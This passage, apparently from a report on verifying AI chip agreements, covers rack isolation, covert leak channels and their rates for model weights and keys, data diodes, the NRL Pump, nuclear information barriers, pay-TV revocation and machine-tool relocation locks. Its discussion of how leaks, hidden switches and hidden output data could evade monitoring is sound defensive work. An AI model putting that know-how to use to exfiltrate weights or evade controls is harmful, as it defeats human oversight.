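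The cooling water would fall through air into a transparent tank, which would stop sound from travelling through the coolant and expose any cable hidden in the pipe. Soft mountings beneath the racks and air gaps between them would stop vibrations. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if anyone tried to drill up through the floor.

For fibres, the verifier's equipment could receive each light signal, turn it into electrical data and send it on as new light. This would remove messages hidden in extra colours or in the polarisation of the light, but not necessarily those hidden in the timing of packets. The equipment should therefore also send packets on a fixed schedule, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes. MIRI's cheaper alternative is to monitor the fibre for suspicious light and keep secret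 what the sensor can detect, but in theory some messages could escape any sensor. *Experimental unconditionally secure covert communication in dense wavelength-division multiplexing networks* reports sending a message through 10 km of fibre, alongside ordinary traffic, in a way that provably no eavesdropper could detect.

Finally, inspectors would search for hidden hardware. If a fraction p of the racks contains a hidden device and inspectors take apart n racks chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one device is

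P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

provided that they never miss a device in a rack they examine. With ten racks, the chance is 65% if one rack in ten contains a device, but under 10% if only one in a hundred does. To have a 95% chance in the second case, they would need to examine about 300 racks. MIRI assumes a price of $4 million per rack, so if the examination destroyed them it would cost about $1.2 billion. X-rays and visual checks would be far cheaper but might miss a device built into a chip.

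### What the cost estimate includes

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' $32 million price. The estimate assumes mass production for AI data centres worldwide. Power filters are probably the largest item and the most uncertain, because manufacturers now make most of them by hand to order.

The headline percentage does not include the cost of guards, inspectors or destroyed racks. It may also be too low for data centres that train models. A group of racks that only runs models needs a handful of devices to regenerate its light signals, but one used for training may need hundreds. MIRI estimates their cost at a single-digit percentage of the cost of the servers, which could be several times the headline percentage.

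The design comes from a three-week study of published research, and there is no prototype. Some of it rests on well-established physics, such as how steel absorbs radio waves. Other parts rest on the researcher's judgement, including the claim that the survey covers every possible channel and the expectation that intelligence services would know where to look for hidden devices. Nobody has measured how well the jammers and sensors would work around a running rack. MIRI expects that the parties to an agreement would want to build and attack a prototype before trusting the design.

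### What five thousand bits per second can carry

MIRI supports its tolerance by calculating how long a model would take to leak. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, contains 560 billion bits. At 5,000 bits per second:

560,000,000,000 / 5,000 = 112,000,000 seconds

This is about three and a half years, which agrees with MIRI's figure of over three years. Storing each parameter in 4 bits, as some compressed models do, would halve the time.

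The calculation covers only one leak. MIRI's limit applies to each rack or group of racks, and a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would have about 174 groups of 576. If every group leaked a different part of the model at 5,000 bits per second, the whole model would leak in seven and a half days. Using so many transmitters would greatly increase the risk of discovery, but a treaty should set a limit for the whole site as well as for each enclosure.

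The table compares the allowance with some of the measured rates. It ignores the extra time needed to correct errors.

| Channel | Bits per second | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak the 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat between neighbouring computers | 0.002 | 32 hours | 8 million years |
| Magnetic field of a server, at 1 metre | 1 | 4 minutes | 18,000 years |
| Magnetic field of a consumer GPU, at 10 cm | 133 | 2 seconds | 133 years |
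| MIRI's allowance | 5,000 | 0.05 seconds | 3.5 years |
| Radio from a desktop's memory, at close range | 300,000 | Under a millisecond | 22 days |
| Ultrasound through 63.5 mm of steel | 17 million | Under a millisecond | 9 hours |
| Hidden signal in optical fibre | 16 billion | Under a millisecond | 35 seconds |

The allowance is therefore reasonable for model weights, but it protects neither a key nor a location. About 49 bits can identify any square metre of the Earth's surface, and sending them would take a hundredth of a second. Even the magnetic field that MIRI leaves out as too slow could carry a key in seconds, at least from the consumer GPUs that Xiao and colleagues tested.

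The allowance of 5,000 bits per second could also matter to a treaty partner, because at six bytes per word it is enough to send about 100 words per second, or 9 million words a day. An eight-rack group has enough memory to run a very large model by itself, so an operator could run an undeclared model inside one enclosure and send out its answers as text. The operator would first have to get the model inside, which MIRI would make harder by regularly wiping the machines' memory. Cankaya and colleagues also regard secret computations with very short results as the main remaining risk, and they think trying to stop every bit is probably futile.

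If the data centre serves customers, the permitted traffic may be a bigger problem than any physical leak. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could hide up to 40 million bits per second in its models' answers, even if the verifier reran the computations to check the answers. That is 8,000 times the 5,000-bit allowance, and enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days.

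MIRI's defences would also create new security risks for the operator. The verifier would install an antenna beside the racks, which is the kind of nearby receiver a thief needs. The operator cannot predict the jammer's output, so its "noise" could contain an encrypted message, just as the random number in a digital signature can. The metal enclosure should weaken that message, but the operator would have to trust that no other receiver was inside it.

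## Systems in service: data diodes and sealed inspection equipment

Armed forces and industrial companies have used one-way data links since at least the 1990s, and nuclear inspectors have tried for about as long to measure secret objects without learning what is secret about them. This equipment was built for purposes other than checking AI chips, but real operators and inspectors have used it, which is not true of the designs for AI chips.

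### How a data diode works

An ordinary fibre link has two strands, one for each direction. A data diode has a single strand, with only a light source at the sending end and only a light detector at the receiving end. Data therefore cannot travel back along the fibre, even if an attacker controls every computer on both sides.

This causes a problem for ordinary software, which expects replies. TCP, the protocol that carries most file transfers, starts with messages in both directions and resends anything that the receiver does not acknowledge. Diode makers therefore add a computer called a proxy on each side. Nexor's *Data Diode FAQs* describes the arrangement, which works like this for a file:

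1. The sender's computer transfers the file to the first proxy, which returns all the replies that TCP requires.
2. The first proxy strips off the TCP wrapping and sends the bare data through the diode.
3. The second proxy collects the data, starts a new TCP connection on its own side and delivers the file.

The sender's software reports success as soon as the file reaches the first proxy, so if the second proxy is switched off, the file is lost and nobody on the sending side finds out.

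Diodes can be fast. OT Security Notes' *Data Diodes* (2026) lists speeds from 10 million to 10 billion bits per second. At the top speed, a one-terabyte AI model would cross in about 13 minutes.

### Replacing lost data without a reply

Networks divide data into packets and sometimes lose a few. A sender that cannot receive reports of lost packets has to send extra data in advance. The simplest method is to send everything several times. A more efficient one is an error-correcting code, which adds packets calculated from the others. Suppose three packets contain the numbers 12, 7 and 30, and the sender adds a fourth containing their sum, 49. If the 7 goes missing, the receiver can calculate it as 49 − 12 − 30. The receiver can recover any one lost packet this way.

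Better codes do the same for large files. The table assumes a file of 1,000 packets, each with an independent 1% chance of loss, and an ideal code that can rebuild the file from any 1,000 of the packets sent. Practical codes may need slightly more than 1,000 packets.

| Method | Packets sent | Chance that the whole file arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Send once | 1,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Send twice | 2,000 | 90% |
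| Send three times | 3,000 | 99.9% |
| Add 30 packets from a code | 1,030 | Over 99.9999% |

In practice, packet losses come in bursts. *Packetloss explained* reports that most of the lost packets had crossed the diode but were dropped by the receiving computer because its queue was full. If 50 packets in a row were dropped, the 30 extra ones would not be enough to recover them. The paper suggests sending more slowly or speeding up the receiving program, as well as adding a code. A licence for an AI chip would be easier to deliver because it could fit in a single packet, which the sender could repeat every minute for a day.

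### Which way the diode points

Military networks usually point the diode inwards, so information can enter the network but not leave it. *SINA One Way*, a manufacturer's data sheet in NATO's product catalogue, describes a diode that carries data from the internet into a secret network at up to a billion bits per second and is approved for information classified up to NATO SECRET. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure* describes a similar link, which Sandia first licensed to a company called Owl in 1998.

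Operators of factories and power stations often install data diodes so that data can flow out but not in, because they worry more about sabotage than about leaked secrets. Engineers can then read a turbine's temperature remotely but cannot send the turbine a command. For US nuclear power plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes a layered network in which data flows only outwards from the safety systems.

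An air-gapped AI site might need two data diodes. One could carry licences and time signals in to the chips. The other could carry copies of the cluster's traffic to sealed checking equipment and prevent that equipment from sending anything back to the cluster. The second diode would not stop the checking equipment from leaking what it received, so the equipment would need its own isolation from the outside.

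A firewall, which is software that decides which packets may pass, does not give the same guarantee. A rule that allows only outgoing connections still has to let replies in, and replies can carry data. The rule can also fail if the software has an exploitable flaw or someone changes the settings. OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode*, which is marketing for diodes, makes this contrast. The contrast is sound for the fibre itself, but the proxies on each side are ordinary computers, and an attacker can break into the receiving one by sending it a malicious file.

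### What a certificate covers

Some governments require hardware controls. According to Security Wizardry's product listing *Forcepoint Data Diode*, the US "Raise the Bar" guidelines require systems that connect networks of different classifications to pass data through a one-way control.

Buyers can also look for a certificate under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Its seven levels show how thoroughly the evaluators examined a product, not how much protection it gives. At level 4, they review the design and test the product. At level 7, the maker must also describe the design in formal mathematics, and a diode is one of the few products simple enough for that level to be practical. OPSWAT advertises level 4 for one of its diodes, and NCC Group's *Harden your industrial control systems (ICS)* (2023) advertises level 7 for the Fox DataDiode, both with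 a "plus" for meeting extra requirements.

Evaluators check only the claims in a document called the security target. For a diode, the main claim is that no data can flow backwards, and the evaluation may leave out the proxies. The evaluation cannot show whether a particular site installed the diode the right way round, or whether another cable runs past it. An operator can check the direction with a light meter, but a verifier looking for hidden cables has to search the building. Researchers have also measured emissions from power cables and processors, which bypass the diode.

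A certificate also doesn't cover the data. An inward diode that lets in a licence can also let in a malicious software update, which could stop the chips or install a program that sends secrets out through one of those emissions. The operator can require a signature on everything that enters, but this doesn't help if the signer is dishonest or a thief has the signing key. An operator who distrusts the verifier would want the inward link to accept only short messages in a fixed format, such as a chip number and an expiry date, and to reject anything that could be a program.

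### The Pump

Some users need to know whether their messages arrived. A military database that copies its records to a more secret network, for example, needs confirmation that each record arrived before it deletes its own copy. In 1993 Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory designed the Pump, a device that sits between the two networks and lets only acknowledgements back out.

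An acknowledgement with fixed wording can still leak information through its timing. Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues (1996), in *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes*, give the example of a malicious program on the secret side that can make each acknowledgement take either 1 or 2 milliseconds. Let N(t) be the number of different patterns of acknowledgements that fill exactly t milliseconds. The last one took either 1 millisecond or 2, so

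N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)

This is the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), which grows by a factor of about 1.618 at each step. The capacity is therefore log₂ 1.618, or 0.69 bits per millisecond, so a 256-bit key would leak in under 0.4 seconds.

Sending every acknowledgement after the same fixed delay would close this channel, but the delay would have to be long enough for the slowest delivery. The Pump uses a compromise:

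1. The outside computer sends a message to the Pump, which stores it.
2. The Pump waits for a random time and then sends its own acknowledgement to the outside computer.
3. Separately, the Pump delivers the message to the secret network and deletes its copy once the receiver confirms.
4. The Pump keeps a running average of how quickly the receiver accepts messages, and uses it as the average of the random waits in step 2.

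If the receiver slows down, the acknowledgements also slow down on average, so the outside computer does not overfill the Pump. But the malicious program can now only shift the average timing, not set the timing of any one acknowledgement, so an accomplice outside has to time many acknowledgements to detect the shift.

To estimate roughly how much this helps, suppose the program could switch the average wait between 1 and 2 milliseconds, and the waits followed an exponential distribution, a common model for random delays. The accomplice would need about 25 acknowledgements to tell the two averages apart with 95% reliability. The program could then leak about 27 bits per second instead of 690, and the key would take about ten seconds. The real Pump should do better because its running average responds slowly, and *Directed information and the NRL network pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues,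 2010) derives an upper limit on the leak in certain situations. Even so, the Pump protects large secrets better than it protects keys. An AI site that received only one licence a day would leak much less, since it would return only one acknowledgement a day, but it could manage with a plain diode and repeated messages.

Kang and colleagues concluded that the road from theory to a working Pump was "full of many potholes". One of the two prototypes ran on a high-security operating system with poor support for networks, and writing every message to disk made it slow. The other worked at the level of TCP, where an acknowledgement shows only that a packet reached the other computer. It could therefore delete a message before the receiving program had saved it, which the Pump was supposed to prevent. Both prototypes also needed a separate adapter for each application. A later history by Kang,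 Moskowitz and Chincheck also covers difficulties with manufacturing and certification.

### Copying a nuclear plant's instrument data

Nuclear safeguards are inspections to confirm that a country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors normally rely on their own instruments, but they could learn more from the plant's. The operator does not want an inspector's device to interfere with production, and inspectors want data that the operator has not altered.

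Sandia and the European Commission developed the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) to satisfy both. *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation* (Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues) describes a box about the size of a bar of soap that the operator plugs into an instrument's cable. The operator's wires run unbroken through the box, so the instrument keeps working if the box loses power. A small circuit inside senses the signals and passes a copy across a one-way electrical barrier. On the far side, a small computer timestamps, signs and encrypts the copy, then sends it to the inspector's computer.

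The barrier is one-way, but the link from the box to the inspector uses TCP, so data flows both ways on it. This is reasonable at a nuclear plant, where the operator has agreed to share everything the box can read and mainly wants to keep the inspector's commands off its own wires. An AI operator would object, because a similar box on a cluster's network could read customers' data and model weights, and the operator could not check what was leaving in the box's encrypted output.

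*Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, reports that the developers tried to send data from the box onto the operator's line and that none arrived. They also found a conflict between the two sides' requirements. The box's clock is not synchronised with the instrument's, so in theory the box can occasionally misread a bit. A normal receiver could request the data again, but EDAS cannot, because it must not interfere. The developers could not produce the error in months of testing. A passive tap on an AI cluster would face the same conflict, and rare errors would have many more chances to occur because the cluster carries far more data.

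The field trial took place at Westinghouse's Springfields fuel factory in England, at a gate where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride enter and leave. One box copied data from a barcode scanner and another from a scale. *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* (Thomas, Hymel and colleagues) reports that the boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weighings over nine months, and that all of them matched the operator's records. With no errors in 1,361 events, the true error rate is probably below about 0.2%. The operator reported no interference with the plant, and Euratom, the European inspectorate, called the trial a full success.

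The comparison with the operator's records shows that the boxes copied the data accurately, but not that the operator was honest. The scale sent its readings to a weighing terminal, and the box was connected to the terminal's output, so it received a weight only when the plant's own system requested one. An operator could have hidden a cylinder by weighing it without requesting a reading, or by bypassing the scale. Any tap has this weakness if the operator controls what happens upstream of it.

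The trial also exposed weaknesses that a cheating operator could have used. Hymel and Thomas (2016), in *EDAS Technology and Commercialization*, list them:

- The box's clock reset whenever it lost power.
- The box could not detect that somebody had unplugged the operator's cable. The operator had insisted on being able to bypass the box, so this was easy to do.
- Data could pass unnoticed along spare wires in the same cable.
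- The case did not show signs of tampering, which left the signing key exposed.

Sandia's next version detected unplugged cables and activity on spare wires. It had a battery, a clock accurate to within three minutes a year (five parts per million), and a circuit that destroyed the key within about 50 millionths of a second if someone opened the case. The parts cost about $370 per box in a batch of ten, so price was not an obstacle. But progress was slow. Thomas and Hymel (2016), in *AS41*, report that the first draft of the European agreement dates from 2006. In December 2016, Sandia was still discussing production with vendors.

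The operator also worried about what the inspector could learn by combining the two streams. From repeated barcodes and weights, an inspector could work out how much uranium the factory processed and how long each cylinder stayed. An AI operator would face the same problem if several harmless-looking measurements together revealed a model's size or when it was trained.

### A green light or a red light

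Checking a nuclear warhead is closer to checking an AI cluster, because the measurement itself is secret. The radiation from a warhead reveals its design, so the detector needs an information barrier that releases only the agreed result.

The United Kingdom and Norway started to build one together in 2007. It had a radiation detector and an electronic unit with two lights, green if the agreed material was present and red if not. The unit deleted all its data as soon as it showed the result. They tried it in June 2009 in a mock dismantling exercise, in which Norway played a country with nuclear weapons and British inspectors represented a country without them. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) report that the device worked on all four occasions and that both teams had high confidence in the outcome.

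The two teams only pretended to check that the equipment could be trusted, so the exercise left out the hardest part. A green light showed that a container held the right material, but the inspectors also wanted to know whether the object was a real weapon or just a lump of that material. The report calls this the "initialisation problem", does not solve it, and says the device was not ready for use. In later work, described in their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, Norway and the United Kingdom learned how to test whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above an agreed threshold, but this still would not identify a weapon.

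Practical difficulties in the exercise would also affect sealed equipment in a data centre. The inspectors sealed doors and containers with glitter stickers, then photographed the random glitter patterns and later compared them. The comparison worked well, but some seals began to peel off painted walls, and applying and checking so many took a long time. At times inspectors outnumbered escorts, which would have let some inspectors take measurements unsupervised.

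### Who touches the box last

The inspector needs to confirm that the device's result is genuine, and the host needs to confirm that the device will not reveal secrets. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) calls the first authentication and the second certification. Whoever has the device last before the measurement could alter it. Under New START, the US–Russian arms treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors sent their equipment 30 days ahead, and the host could spend eight hours partly dismantling it with an inspector present. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) reports that the host also stored the equipment between visits, and that these conditions give the host a good opportunity to tamper.

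Tolk warns of a hidden switch that makes the device work correctly in every test and give false results in real use. Testing the device on known samples would not reveal such a switch. The inspector might look for one by taking the device apart after use, but the host will not release a device that has measured a secret object. The British and Norwegian design allowed inspectors to examine every module after use except the one that processed the data, where a hidden switch would be most useful.

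One remedy is to take devices apart before the measurement. If the host supplies ten identical devices, the inspector can pick one at random to use and dismantle the other nine. A host that has altered one of the ten then has a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of exposure, assuming the inspector would recognise the alteration. Tolk also recommends buying parts anonymously, so that an adversary does not know which ones to alter.

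The host has to consider the device's timing as well as its lights. A device that stops as soon as it has collected enough radiation finishes sooner for a stronger source, so the measurement time reveals something about the warhead. Running every measurement for the same fixed time would prevent this.

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, reviewed three decades of these devices and found none that satisfied both sides. They blamed the electronics, because modern chips have so many parts that nobody can rule out a hidden one, and most of the prototypes used commercial processors or software. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, add that signing a sensor's data does not help if somebody has altered the sensor.

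Kütt and Glaser therefore based their barrier on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has only about 4,200 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped all of them. The processor was designed in the 1970s, before this kind of warhead inspection had been invented, so its designers could not have planned to sabotage it. The computer sorted radiation readings into twelve groups, compared them with a reference and detected subtle differences in two to three minutes.

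Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, went further and used no digital processor. They fired neutrons through an object and counted those that arrived within two short time windows. Different forms of uranium absorb different numbers of neutrons in these windows. The circuit has about 500 ordinary components, large enough to check with X-rays, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal. In tests it distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. Because it displays counts instead of a pass or fail, a foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam prevents the inspector from working out the object's design. They have not yet worked out how to certify the components or check the detector, cables and power supply, any of which a cheat could alter instead of the circuit.

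Equipment this simple could not examine an AI cluster. The Apple IIe could record at most 20,000 events a second, whereas a single link between AI servers can carry hundreds of billions of bits a second. But simple hardware could control what information leaves the room. Kütt and Glaser describe an American prototype in which a computer running Windows made the measurements and a basic 8-bit chip served as the barrier. At an AI site, a fast computer could check the traffic while a circuit of a few hundred parts let out one "pass" or "fail" a day at a fixed time. The operator could inspect that circuit and be confident about the size of any leak. The verifier would still have to trust the fast computer, because the barrier does not check whether the result is correct.

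## Systems in service: broadcast permissions and location locks

Satellite television companies grant and withdraw permission for millions of receivers that never reply, and pirates have worked hard to defeat these controls. Makers of machine tools and satellite receivers have also sold equipment that stops working in the wrong place or at the wrong speed. Unlike the laboratory tests of satellite signals, these systems have faced owners with a motive to cheat.

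### How pay television grants permission

A satellite sends the same signal to everyone beneath it, so the broadcaster scrambles the picture and controls who can unscramble it. Most systems use a smart card, a plastic card containing a small computer and some secret keys, which the subscriber puts into the receiver:

1. The broadcaster scrambles the picture with a short key called a control word, which it replaces about every ten seconds.
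2. It encrypts each control word with a longer-lasting service key and broadcasts the result alongside the picture.
3. It also broadcasts entitlement messages, which every receiver picks up but only a particular card or group of cards can decrypt. One message might deliver next month's service key, and another might cancel a channel.
4. The receiver passes the messages to the card. If the card has the service key and the right entitlement, it decrypts the control word and gives it to the receiver, which unscrambles the next ten seconds.

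When a subscriber stops paying, the broadcaster can send a message that makes the card cancel its own entitlement. This method fails open, because the card keeps working if the message never arrives. The broadcaster can instead change the service key and not send that card the new one. The card then stops working when the key changes, even if it receives no messages, so this method fails closed.

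### DirecTV and the read-only cards

DirecTV, the biggest American satellite broadcaster, claimed about 9.5 million US subscribers in early 2001, according to Sound & Vision's *The DirecTV Empire Strikes back*. Pirates reprogrammed its "H" cards, which came with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999, to open every channel. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) describes the contest that followed:

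1. DirecTV broadcast a program that searched each card for pirate code and damaged the software of any card that contained it.
2. Pirates made their cards read-only after reprogramming them, so DirecTV could no longer put its program on them.
3. DirecTV sent a few bytes of data to all H cards and reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card without those bytes. Pirates had to add the bytes by hand or make their cards writable again.
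4. By November 2000, DirecTV had made 63 of these small updates. Pirates realised that the bytes were pieces of a program, and predicted that it would let DirecTV disable their cards on command.
5. On Sunday 21 January 2001, DirecTV gave the command. The program wrote an endless loop into a part of the card's memory that nobody could change a second time.

A read-only card protected pirates only while blocking a message had no consequences. Once the receiver required the latest bytes, a pirate who blocked them lost the picture. DirecTV could impose this requirement because it controlled both the receiver and the card, and the pirates had altered only the card.

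Nobody knows how many cards the command destroyed. The Register reported thousands, the Los Angeles Business Journal reported hundreds of thousands, and Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* relayed an estimate of 100,000, or 98% of the pirates' access. The cards could not report to DirecTV, which told the Los Angeles Business Journal that it could not tell whether a viewer was using a hacked card. DirecTV had to study seized cards and design a signal to disable others like them. It had an easier target in July 1999, when it shut down cards that US customs agents had sold in an undercover operation. The Department of Justice counted 3,195 sales to dealers and 382 to individuals.

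Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* reported that DirecTV called the 2001 attack its most successful so far but described such countermeasures as a short-term solution. Dozens of websites were soon selling workarounds, according to Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates*. The command reportedly had no effect on pirates who used a computer to imitate a card. Hacked versions of the next card, the "HU", were already on sale.

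Another form of piracy, card sharing, leaves the card unaltered. A subscriber connects a genuine card to the internet and forwards each control word to other people's receivers. Those receivers already get the picture from the satellite at millions of bits per second, so the subscriber only has to send them a 64-bit control word every ten seconds. A smuggler who relays a location key from an approved hall to a distant chip would exploit the same weakness. Broadcasters can make the card encrypt the control word for one receiver, but pirates can then attack that receiver.

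### Encrypting for everyone except a few

A television satellite has enough capacity to send every card its own message. If each message took 50 bytes, a full round for 9.5 million cards would take 475 megabytes. Repeating the round every hour, to reach receivers that had been off, would use about a million bits per second. A slower channel needs a shorter message, and so does a disc, which has limited space and cannot be changed after manufacture. Broadcast encryption is the study of how to construct a single message that only permitted devices can read, even after others have been revoked.

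*Broadcast Encryption* (Fiat and Naor, 1993) begins with two obvious methods for sending a message to permitted devices only. The sender can encrypt the message separately for each permitted device, which makes the transmission very long, or create a key for every possible group of devices and give each device the keys of all its groups. With only 20 devices, each would have to store 2¹⁹, or 524,288, keys.

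Their simplest scheme avoids both problems. For each device x, the sender creates a key Kₓ and gives it to every device except x. To revoke devices 3 and 7, the sender encrypts with

K = K₃ ⊕ K₇

where ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit, so that nobody can work out the result without both. Device 3 lacks K₃, device 7 lacks K₇, and every other device has both. But if the owners of the two revoked devices share their keys, they can calculate K. Fiat and Naor call a scheme k-resilient if it withstands any k revoked devices working together, so this one is only 1-resilient. In their most efficient scheme for larger groups, the length of the transmission grows slightly faster than k². With 1,000 cooperating devices, k² is already a million, so the scheme would save nothing over a million separate messages.

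*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) gives two revocation methods that work no matter how many revoked devices cooperate. A stateless receiver, such as a DVD player that is never online, works only from its original keys and the current message. This would suit an isolated chip that had missed a year of broadcasts.

The complete-subtree method groups the devices into pairs, the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on. Every group has a key, counting a single device as a group of one, and each device stores the keys of all the groups it belongs to. The sender finds the largest groups that contain no revoked device and encrypts a fresh session key once with each group's key. With eight devices and device 3 revoked, the groups are {1, 2}, {4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, so the sender needs three ciphertexts.

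The subset-difference method lets the sender address a branch with an exception, such as "all eight except 3", using one ciphertext. A device belongs to far too many such groups to store a key for each, so it stores labels and calculates the keys from them. From the label at one join, a device can calculate the labels and keys below it but not those above. Each device receives labels for branches beside its own path through the tree but none on the path, so it cannot calculate the key of any group that excludes it.

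For N devices, of which r are revoked, the largest numbers of ciphertexts are:

complete subtree: r × log₂(N/r)
subset difference: 2r − 1

For a million devices and 1,000 revocations, the complete-subtree method needs up to 1,000 × log₂(1,000), or about 10,000 ciphertexts. The subset-difference method needs at most 1,999, and simulations by Naor and colleagues suggest an average of about 1,250. The table assumes 16 bytes for each ciphertext and three bytes to identify each point in the tree. A subset-difference group needs two such points, one for the branch and one for the exception.

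| Method | Keys or labels in each device | Ciphertexts | Ciphertexts alone | With group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate message to each device | 1 | 999,000 | 16,000 kB | 19,000 kB |
| Complete subtree | 21 | Up to 10,000 | 160 kB | 190 kB |
| Subset difference, worst case | 211 | 1,999 | 32 kB | 44 kB |
| Subset difference, average | 211 | 1,250 | 20 kB | 28 kB |

Any of the tree messages would fit on a disk or pass through a data diode in an instant, but they would be slow to send over a satellite navigation channel. At the 20 bits per second that Galileo gives each satellite for authentication, the complete-subtree message would take about 21 hours and the worst-case subset-difference message about five.

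The message is much shorter if the revoked devices are neighbours in the tree. If a maker numbered its chips in order and 1,000 consecutive ones disappeared in a single shipment, the sender could exclude whole branches and would need at most a few dozen ciphertexts. Naor and colleagues point out that excluding branches can also revoke all the devices from one manufacturer. This helps explain their estimate for DVD Audio discs, which reserve 3 megabytes for revocation data. In that space, the method then in use could revoke about 10,000 players, and subset difference could revoke about 250,000.

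### Withholding a key or sending a list

A regulator could instead broadcast a signed revocation list, which contains the numbers of the revoked devices. At 20 bits per number, a list of 1,000 devices takes 2.5 kB, and the signature adds about 64 bytes. The list is one-seventeenth the size of the worst subset-difference message, and Galileo's channel could carry it in 17 minutes. Fiat and Naor treat the overhead of identifying the permitted devices separately from the overhead of encrypting for them, and a list has only the first.

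The list is short because it relies on each revoked chip to receive it, find its own number and stop. The signature prevents the owner from editing the list, but the owner can still withhold it from the chip, and an owner who can alter the chip's software can remove the check. With broadcast encryption, altering the software does not help, because the revoked chip does not have the keys to decrypt the message.

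A designer can make a list fail closed by having the chip refuse to run without a recent one. The chip then needs a trustworthy clock to reject old lists. Pay television doesn't have this problem because the permission and the programme arrive through the same broadcast. An old service key opens only old programmes, so a pirate gains little by replaying it. An AI chip gets its data and software from its operator, so last year's permission is just as useful for this year's work. A licence for AI chips therefore has to make the chip depend on fresh messages, as a television receiver already does.

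Lists are more secure in one respect, because the chip needs only the regulator's public key. Broadcast encryption puts secrets in every device, and an owner who extracts them from one permitted device can use them in any number of revoked ones. To trace the source, Naor and colleagues propose that the sender obtain a pirate device and feed it messages in which some of the ciphertexts are useless. When the device stops decrypting, the sender knows which group's key it was using, splits that group and tests again, until it has identified the original owner. Obtaining a pirate device would be harder with a chip in a foreign data centre than with a card on sale at a trade show.

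The sender's copy of the keys is another target, since anyone who stole it could write permissions for every device. In *Public Key Broadcast Encryption for Stateless Receivers*, Dodis and Fazio adapted the subset-difference method so that the sender needs only a public key of constant size. A regulator could then keep the secret keys away from the computer that sends the messages. The regulator would also have to sign each message, because anyone with the public key could produce one.

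### Machine tools that lock when moved

The most precise computer-controlled lathes and milling machines can make parts for missiles and nuclear weapons, so governments restrict their export. As with AI chips, a buyer in a permitted country can resell a machine. American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs* reports that the Japanese maker Marubeni Citizen put relocation detectors in machines for Asian countries in 2001 and in all its new machines from April 2007. After each move, the machine will not restart until the maker issues a new password. In December 2007, Yamazaki Mazak announced the same policy for all its new machines, according to IndustryWeek's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance* (2007).

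The maker learns of a move only because the owner must request a password. American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* explains that even a move within the same factory requires one. The machine cannot cut metal until the owner contacts the company for the password, and the company can then ask where the machine is and why it moved.

Moving a large machine requires disconnecting it from the mains, so the detector needs either a battery to sense motion in transit or a way to compare the machine's position before and after. If the battery dies, the machine should stay locked until the maker issues a new code, just as a chip should when the battery for its internal clock dies.

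Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) began by offering exporters easier approval if they used the locks. Its *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2010) eased the rules on prior consent for machines that need a password or similar authentication after a move. In March 2014, METI made the detectors compulsory for machines that exporters stocked in certain regions before finding a buyer. CISTEC, the industry's export-control centre, protested in *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015). It asked METI to exempt seven destinations, including Singapore and Taiwan, and argued that Japanese makers already had a heavier burden than their Western competitors. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（規制の合理化・適正化）* (2025) added another incentive by letting exporters use a bulk licence to ship machines with detectors to some destinations.

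The industry believes the locks work. In CISTEC's *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021), the industry acknowledged that machine tools accounted for almost all the cases in which foreign buyers broke their pledges not to move or resell Japanese goods without permission. It asked METI not to count a case as a violation if the lock had made the machine unusable. As proof, the exporter would supply photographs of the whole machine, the locked control panel and the serial number, which would show only that the machine was locked at the time. The request implies that locks do trip after unauthorised moves, but it gives no numbers.

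Evidence from Russia shows how machines can get past a relocation lock, but includes no confirmed case of anyone breaking one. Ukraine's sanctions envoy said in August 2025 that METI had found more than 300 lathes from the Japanese maker Tsugami missing after their sale to seven Chinese companies. About 30 had turned up in Russia, according to StateWatch's *“Lost” Machines* (2025). StateWatch does not mention relocation locks, so it is unclear whether locks failed or the lathes never had them.

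Customs records in The Insider's *Yen don't stink* show that Tsugami shipments to Russia rose from $2.5 million in 2021 to $62 million in 2024, mainly through China. Only 4 of the 206 shipments in 2024 contained machines marked as used. A lock that detects when a machine is moved after installation won't stop someone from using a new machine that is first installed in Russia. To prevent that, the maker would have to confirm the machine's location before issuing its first password.

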